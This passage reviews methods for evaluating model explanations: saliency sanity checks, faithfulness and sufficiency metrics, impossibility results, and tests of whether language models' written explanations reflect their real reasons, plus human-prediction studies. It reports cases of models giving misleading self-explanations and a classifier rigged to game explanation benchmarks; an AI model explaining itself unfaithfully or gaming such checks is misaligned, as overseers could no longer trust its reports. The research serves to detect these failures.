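| Tool | Consistency | Correctness | Sufficiency (low is good) | Distinct words shown |
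|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | perfect | 0 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Relevance | perfect | 1 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Whole passage | perfect | 0.14 | 0 | 31 |

All three tools are perfectly consistent because none of them draws a sample. The relevance tool's correctness is four times LIRME's 0.25, even though nine of its ten terms don't occur in the passage. The whole-passage tool would also get a perfect Mean Rank Correlation, since ranking documents by their full text reproduces the original order.

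Reporting all four columns would expose each of these tools, but a cleverer tool could still score reasonably well on most of them. Suppose it returns the words that the passage shares with the query. Its list would be short and perfectly consistent, and would include "thai" and "life", the invented ranker's two strongest words. But the list would be right only because rankers usually respond to query words. If a faulty ranker scored passages purely by length, the tool would return the same list and be wrong.

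Even a fixed list can score well against some references. OpenXAI compares every explanation of a logistic regression with the model's coefficients, so a tool that returned the coefficients for every input would get a perfect score. Rawal and colleagues object that a measure of local explanations shouldn't always favour the same explanation when the input or the model changes. They point out that measures based only on order and sign give an explanation the same score for a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other.

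### Randomising the model

The tools above would give the same output if the search company replaced its ranker. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations of image classifiers for this fault. A saliency map is an attribution that assigns each pixel a number. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and made the map again. If a method depends on what the network has learned, the map should change a lot. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output layer downwards and, in a separate test, one layer at a time.

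In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by a coarser map from a late layer. Both methods' maps stayed almost the same when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Ordinary gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which is the coarse map alone.

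The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird's outline was still visible in the map after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel values had changed. The rank correlation fell to about zero with the signs included and stayed higher without them.

Later critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but dispute what the test measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can cause a method to fail. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, accurate maps of a trained network and a random network may both highlight the digit. They therefore trained a network on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only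 the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did ordinary gradients, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but better when they hid parts of the image. One of their two reasons for doubting the randomisation test is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the network can't respond to it whatever the weights above them are. A faithful map must then give the lake low importance both before and after randomisation, so the two maps stay similar.

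They also object that noise can score well. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images, is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns, so a tool that returned random numbers would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

The same problem would arise if a search company randomised its neural ranker and ran EXS again. With only 100 copies, two runs on the same ranker can produce noticeably different lists. Low agreement after randomisation would mean little unless two runs on the unchanged ranker agreed much more closely.

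Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

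Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel values. A tool that returns random numbers produces explanations of about the same complexity both times, so it scores about zero and no longer beats other methods. However, the test assumes that an explanation of a random network should be more complex, which isn't necessarily true of every faithful method.

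The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation. After randomisation, the most important tenth of the explanation map overlapped with that of the original by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but cosine similarity is naturally high when all weights are positive. For example, two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

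In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), researchers randomised a network's last three layers and compared a new method's maps before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 but SSIM was only about 0.5, so whether the method passes depends on which measure is used.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the model's outputs, so they seem harder to satisfy with an arbitrary list. But a developer who controls the model can raise both scores and leave the explanation as it was. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this by adding a detector to a text classifier. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.)

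The detector identifies whether the input is a full text, only the words selected by the explanation, or the text without those words. Full texts go to the original classifier. The software returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted class for the selected words alone and 0 for the text without them. Suppose the original classifier's confidence in its prediction for a film review is 0.7 and falls to 0.4 when the selected words are removed. The comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector, the confidence after removal is 0, so the comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum for that prediction.

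The table shows the results for film reviews, with the most important 10% of words as the rationale. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the original definition, in which lower is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: with detector | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
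| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the detector, random explanations beat ordinary LIME on both measures, although the classifier's accuracy on full reviews stayed the same. Sufficiency improved less because the classifier was already confident when given only the selected words.

The rows for random explanations may be unreliable, because the paper prints exactly the same numbers for a second dataset, BoolQ, which looks like a copying error. But comprehensiveness shows the same reversal on MultiRC, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions, where the detector raised it from 0.10 to 0.75 for random explanations, compared with 0.31 for ordinary LIME.

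The altered classifier does lose its confidence without the selected words, so the scores are correct, but they describe its behaviour on fragments that no user would submit. The trick also requires control over the model, so it doesn't affect a comparison of EXS and LIRME on one fixed ranker. It could decide a contest in which each team submits its own model and explanations. Developers with this control can also build models that mislead LIME and SHAP, like the deceptive ones that Rawal and colleagues tested.

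Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a pair of measures from Neil Jethani and colleagues designed to detect another kind of cheating. A system that selects words and then classifies them can encode its answer in the selection, such as by choosing a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. EVAL-X checks whether a separate classifier, trained on texts with random words missing, can find the right answer from the selected words. Seeing only a full stop shouldn't help this classifier.

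The researchers selected the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The separate classifier was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% of the time with 100. The original classifier was right 92.5% of the time on full reviews. The drop with ten words was too small to count as cheating under the researchers' 10% threshold. Like the relevance tool, this method returns words that suit the answer without checking which words the model used.

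### What an accurate attribution can leave unknown

An attribution can be exactly right by its own definition and still fail to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the importances add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs.
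- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the importance it would have on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. To see the problem, suppose three rankers use only a document's title score. The document being explained has a title score of 10, and the baseline document has a title score of 0. By completeness, the importance of the title score for each ranker must equal the difference between that ranker's outputs for the two documents.

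| Title score | Ranker A | Ranker B | Ranker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 (this document) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Importance of title score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The importance of the title score doesn't show whether a better title would help a document. The importance is the same for rankers A and B, but raising the title score to 11 helps the document under A and hurts it under B. Rankers A and C behave identically for title scores between 8 and 11, but the importance is 0.50 for one and zero for the other.

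The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class that includes functions that bend like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class. Under these assumptions, for any importance value and any two local behaviours, the class contains two models with that importance, one for each behaviour.

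Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no such test can score above 0.5 on one without scoring below 0.5 on the other.

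This rules out two common inferences unless the user knows more about the model. A positive importance doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an importance of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers made the second inference, treating criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

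A guarantee about the worst-case model might not matter much in practice, so the researchers also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

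The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution. Most attribution methods correctly describe linear models, and the gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem doesn't cover EXS and LIRME because they aren't complete, but that doesn't mean they are reliable. It also applies better to numeric features than to words, because its argument requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a word is often just present or absent.

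The most reliable option is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. A single feature would need only five runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

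*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result: importances for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions of a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for importances assigned to whole groups. For a ranker that responds to "everyday" and "life" together, one importance for the pair may be more accurate than a separate one for each word.

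### Testing the measures themselves

Since a poor explanation can score well, researchers have started to test the measures too. A measure should at least give faithful explanations better scores than random ones. According to Shanklin and colleagues, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* compares measures on this basis.

However, random lists are a weak baseline. LIRME's correctness measure would score the relevance tool's list far above random words, even though neither comes from the ranker. A harder test would use explanations that depend on the input but not on the model, such as the words a passage shares with the query.

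MetaQuantus, a framework from Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, starts from the distinction between validity and reliability. Without a correct explanation to compare with, researchers can't check whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They can still check whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results under similar conditions. MetaQuantus looks for two kinds of failure:

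- **Noise:** it changes the input or the model's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same. The measure's scores should hardly move.
- **Disruption:** it changes the input or the weights drastically. The scores should now change a lot.

A measure could avoid both failures and still be invalid. LIRME's correctness measure scores an explanation by its agreement with words from relevant documents, and those words don't depend on the ranker. The measure might still look reliable for EXS explanations based on a large sample. The explanations and their scores would change little if a researcher altered the ranker slightly, and would probably both change a lot if the researcher randomised it.

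*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, June 2026) applies metamorphic testing, a method software engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output. The method checks whether several outputs are related as they should be. For explanations, it checks whether feature importances match how the model responds when features change. These tests evaluate LIME and SHAP directly, but they also show how much the result depends on what the tester expects.

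The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. A group of about equally accurate models is called a Rashomon set. The table shows how often explanations violated five expectations on 50 test inputs per dataset.

| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
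|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Shifting a feature with low importance has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
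| The output changes for the top two features are in proportion to their importances | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random importances would violate the top-versus-bottom expectation about half the time. LIME and SHAP violate it less often, so their importances clearly contain real information about the models. The differences between their explanations of two models contain much less. If each model had an independent 50% chance of being more sensitive to its own top feature, both would meet the expectation a quarter of the time, giving a violation rate of 75%. The observed rates are close to that. So when SHAP gives two equally accurate models different top features, an engineer has little reason to think that the models work differently.

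Such cases made up 10% to 12% of comparisons for SHAP, 3% for LIME on houses and almost none for LIME on wine. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether LIME correctly found one dominant feature or missed real differences between the models. When they counted all pairs of models, including those with the same top feature, LIME got a perfect score on wine. The fixed-list tool would too, because it lists the same features for every model.

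The proportionality test is unfair to SHAP. SHAP measures how much a feature adds compared with its average value, whereas the test measures how sensitive the model is to the feature. The two can differ widely even in a linear model, so a correct SHAP explanation can violate the test's expectation. Spieker and colleagues likewise say that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method has failed.

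### A checklist for reporting attributions

Many of these problems are easier to notice when researchers state how they produced and tested an attribution. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for authors and reviewers, which they do not present as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the exact output being explained |
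| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping, smoothing or cut-off before display |
| 3 | The baseline |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters inputs |
| 5 | The sampling design, or the path from the baseline to the input |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks |
| 7 | The sample size, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8 | The result of at least one randomisation test |
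| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply to this case |

Sarpong and Commey's example report on a credit-risk model is one paragraph long. Item 10 gives the correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio as a reason the method may understate their joint effect.

For the Thai-life explanation, items 1 and 2 of the checklist would have required Agarwal to state whether the ranker received the field name and identifier along with the passage. Readers would then know whether "contents" and "8139255" are mistakes. The repeated runs in item 7 would have shown how much the order of the ten terms depended on the particular 100 copies.

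Item 8 would expose all three invented tools, because their lists wouldn't change when somebody randomised the ranker. Item 9 is weaker because it requires only one measure of faithfulness, so a researcher could calculate several and report the most flattering. Sarpong and Commey themselves advise using several measures and reporting any disagreement between them, and the checklist would be stronger if it required this.

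## Do these measures carry over to language models?

Explanations of rankers and image classifiers usually point to parts of the input. With language models, researchers can also attribute an output to features inside the network, or ask the model to explain its answer in words. Internal features have an advantage for evaluation because researchers can change them and observe the effect on the output. Written explanations are harder to score because they don't include importance weights.

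### Attributions over internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Each number measures one feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as praise or a mention of food.

Researchers steer a feature by raising its value while the model runs and recording how the output changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, used the effects of steering as a reference for attributions. They studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses one layer's features to separate positive sentences from negative ones. They calculated each feature's SHAP value for the probe's output and averaged it over 2,000 sentences. They then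 steered each of 116 features and measured the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

| Probe | Attribution | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the effect's size and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but almost none of whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. Even the result for importance is fragile. When the researchers tested random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

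The failure on direction probably occurs because the sign of a feature's average SHAP value depends on the background sentences as well as the feature's weight. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average over the background sentences. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, so raising the feature always makes the probe's output more positive. If the feature averages 0.50 in the evaluated sentences and 0.55 in the background, its average SHAP value is 2 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.10. An engineer who took the minus sign to mean that the feature makes the output more negative would steer in the wrong direction.

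Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets of sentences at random from the same dataset, and the background had only 100 sentences. Chance therefore largely determined which set had the higher average, and so the sign of the averaged SHAP value. The probe's weights don't depend on a background, which may be why they predicted direction better. SHAP values for single sentences avoid the averaging. But among active features, they still correlated only weakly with the signed effect of switching a feature off (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network), so the sign of an attribution is a poor guide to which way to steer.

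SHAP explained the probe, while steering changed GPT-2, so this isn't purely a test of SHAP. The linear probe classified 76% of sentences correctly, but it may use features that hardly affect GPT-2's choice of the next word. Agreement between methods was again a poor substitute for testing the model. For the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the steering effects.

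The researchers also tested SHAP on changes they made themselves. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. This fell to 52%, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

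In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a behavioural test for explanations that a language model writes about its own answers:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the question and ask for a new answer and an explanation.
3. If the answer has changed, conclude that the inserted word influenced it.
4. Check whether the new explanation contains the word. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

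*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 70B was told that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. It explained that they could be scrawny or not. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model changed its answer and explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This is poor reasoning, but the explanation passes because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

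The test has two faults. An explanation that repeats the whole question always contains the inserted word, so it always passes. The test also ignores any change in the model's confidence that doesn't change its answer. An inserted word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the total shift in the probabilities of the possible answers:

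shift = ½ Σ |probability before − probability after|

With two possible answers, the shift is 0.48 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Their correlational counterfactual test measures the correlation, over many insertions, between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A model scores well only if its explanations mention influential words more often than other words, so repeating the question in the explanation no longer helps.

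The two versions gave different results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. On common-sense quiz questions, 24% of its explanations left out the word that had changed the answer, the best result on any of the three datasets. But the correlation was 0.08, the worst of the three, because the explanations repeated much of the question. On sentence pairs like the one about the horses, 29% of the explanations left out the word, and the correlation was 0.41.

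Both versions check only whether the explanation contains the word itself. An explanation that called the horses "happy" would get no credit, while one that wrongly dismissed "joyous" as irrelevant would get credit.

### Wordy explanations

A longer explanation mentions more of the question, so it passes the original test more easily. The correlational version can instead favor shorter explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* and found that randomly inserted words rarely change the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. When influential words are this rare, the correlation depends mostly on how often explanations mention words that had no effect.

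An invented example shows how large the bias can be. The table uses the same paper's simpler correlation, which records only whether the answer changed.

| Explanation | Mentions words that changed the answer | Mentions other inserted words | Correlation if 1.4% of insertions change the answer | Correlation if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 90% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
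| Repeats the question | 100% | 100% | undefined | undefined |

The original test scores these explanations only by the first column of percentages, so the one that repeats the question scores best. With the correlation, the brief explanation scores best when influential insertions are rare and the detailed one when they are common, even though the explanations do not change.

The researchers propose F-AUROC as an alternative. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned at each length against the share of other words mentioned, and calculate the area under the outline of the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if, at some length, the explanations mention every influential word and no others. A model that could write both the brief and the detailed explanation would score 0.81, however rare influential words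 were.

Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. But the questions tested common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the plausible ones. Siegel and colleagues warn that scores on such questions could overstate how faithful explanations are when people would disapprove of the real reasons.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compare the inputs behind an answer with the inputs behind its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, has four steps:

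1. Calculate SHAP values for the effect of each input word on the answer.
2. Do the same for each word of the explanation.
3. Turn the values into shares by dividing them by the sum of their absolute sizes, and average the shares over the words of the explanation.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's.

Suppose three input words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.46, which suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on the input words in different proportions.

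CC-SHAP needs no specially written questions, but SHAP hides parts of the input, so the doubts about unnatural text still apply. CC-SHAP was the most consistent measure over three repeated runs. The other tests' results varied a lot because the models wrote different explanations each time, whereas the input shares hardly changed.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce its answer and explanation by separate internal routes, so the two could match even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the answer.

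Their experiments with models from 2023 and earlier support part of this argument. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2's scores are weak evidence about its explanations because it rarely changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the input. It scored about 100% on tests that reward a stable answer and about 0% on tests that reward a change.

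The argument is strongest if faithfulness means describing the model's internal steps, which no test of outputs can confirm. If it means naming the inputs that affect the answer, the insertion test provides relevant evidence, because it checks the explanation against what the model does when the input changes. CC-SHAP provides less evidence, because an explanation that falsely denied any influence from "joyous" could itself depend heavily on that word and so get a high score.

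An explanation can match a model's output without being faithful to how the model produced it. In *TRACE* (2025), a system for rating the reliability of web content, one model produces a reliability score and a second model writes a justification for it. When the researchers altered the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the justification changed to match in 89% of cases. This is evidence that the justification reflects the score, as the researchers say, but it also means that the second model will usually justify whatever score it receives. Its text is therefore no evidence of why the first model chose that score.

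### Planting a known cause

Researchers can test the measures themselves by altering a model so that they know the reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing facts that a model relied on. For example, one altered model might treat Rihanna as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher. Choosing at random would pick the faithful explanation half the time.

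This was tested on four tasks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP picked the faithful one between 35% and 90% of the time. The best measure overall was a paraphrasing test for reasoning written before the answer. It rewords the start of the reasoning, has the model write the rest again, and checks how much the answer changes. It succeeded 51% to 61% of the time, and only five of its eight results were clearly better than chance.

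The word-insertion test never picked the faithful explanation, but this result is misleading because the test only passes or fails each explanation, and a tie counted as a failure. Ties are almost inevitable, since neither explanation of Rihanna's career, for example, is likely to mention a randomly inserted adverb. The type of score made a large difference in another test, which replaces the written reasoning with dots. On fact checking with Qwen, that test picked the faithful explanation 0.8% of the time when scored as pass or fail, and 82% of the time when scored by the change in the model's confidence.

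The planted causes weren't fully reliable either. On a task involving analogies between capital cities, the altered models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other less than half the time. CC-SHAP's lowest and highest results both came from this task, so neither is good evidence about the measure.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) planted preferences instead of facts, by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give particular weights to the options' attributes when making choices. The researchers then asked the models what weights they used. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without this training, asked about the same choices, reported weights that correlated with the trained models' at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports contained information that a sensible guess would have missed, but they were still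 far from accurate.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, because the conclusions drawn from them can vary between tasks and models.

### Predicting the answers of newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions are often irrelevant or produce unnatural text. Like AXE, their test uses real cases instead. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its prediction. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient whose record differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

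gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Repeating the patient's record in the explanation wouldn't help, because the second model already has it.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained useful information. But most of that information didn't require special access to the model. With GPT-5 models, the gain was 36% for their own explanations and 32% for explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. In the other four families, the advantage of a model's own explanations was 2 to 3 percentage points. That small difference is better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain, because a plausible explanation from another model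 provides the rest of the gain.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

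Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that the highest possible gain was 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both models, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

A model can also explain an answer by proposing an edit that would change it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such explanations by whether the edit changes the model's answer, how close the edited text is to the original, and how well the edit overlaps with words that people marked as important, which measures plausibility. The first two scores need to be read together, because a model could easily change its answer by rewriting the whole text.

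### Rerankers that write reasons

Some rankers are language models that write out reasons before they order the results. *ReasonRank* (2025) prompts the model to write out its reasoning and then list passage numbers in order of relevance. For the Thai-life query, such a model might write that one passage answers the question directly because it describes how Thai people enjoy company, and then rank that passage first.

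Ranking quality may not depend on the reasons a model writes. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, 2025) found that a reranker trained to reason ranked passages better with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning had pushed scores towards the extremes, which made partly relevant passages harder to recognise. So the written reasoning affected the scores, but this doesn't show that it described how the model judged the passages. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) also reports that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily improve rankings.

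In *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), the passage scores depend on the reasoning by design. One model writes the reasoning, and a second scores each passage by the attention from the words of the reasoning to that passage, using two of its attention heads (the components that combine information from different words). On average over nine benchmarks, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 3.1 NDCG points higher, on a 100-point scale, than a reranker of the same size that uses attention from the question.

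But reasoning can direct attention to a passage without saying anything in its favour. If the reasoning dismissed a passage at length, its words could still direct a lot of attention to that passage and raise its score. The text would then help cause the ranking but explain it incorrectly.

A search company could test a model's written reasons for a ranking by deleting the sentence cited in them or by using the word-insertion test. If the reranker reads all the candidates together, the company would need to record the whole order, because editing one passage can affect the scores of the others.

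*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) compares models' reasons with a human reference. The researchers asked language models to extract the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles for 120 queries, then compared the extracts with passages that human assessors had highlighted. Precision is the share of the extracted text that the assessors also highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model extracted. The models and the assessors disagreed substantially, especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

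This mainly measures plausibility, though they describe it as a test of whether models are right for the right reasons. The models judged each article's relevance in response to a separate prompt that didn't ask for an extract, so a model could extract exactly the passages that people highlighted and still have based its judgment on something else.

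## Do good scores predict that an explanation helps a person?

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments had linked the measured property to human results. To test for this link, researchers have to score explanations by computer, give the same explanations to people, and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. Few studies have done all three, and most of those found little or no relation. The main exceptions are a study with an artificial task, in which the researchers set how correct the explanations were, and one with a ranking task that closely resembles the measure it was compared with.

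### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

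The researchers tested five explanation methods on film-review excerpts and census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. The researchers made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so even these two results need some caution.

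On film reviews, LIME's gain was 1 point, give or take 10. DeYoung and colleagues had found that LIME scored best on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for a film-review classifier. The two studies used different classifiers and texts, so this is only a hint that explanations with good scores may not help readers.

Colin, Fel and colleagues tested the relation directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), with 1,150 participants and three image classifiers. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, one separated two families of leaves, and one often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the images without explanations.

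| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM's 1.34 means participants predicted the husky classifier's output correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. No method helped with the foxes.

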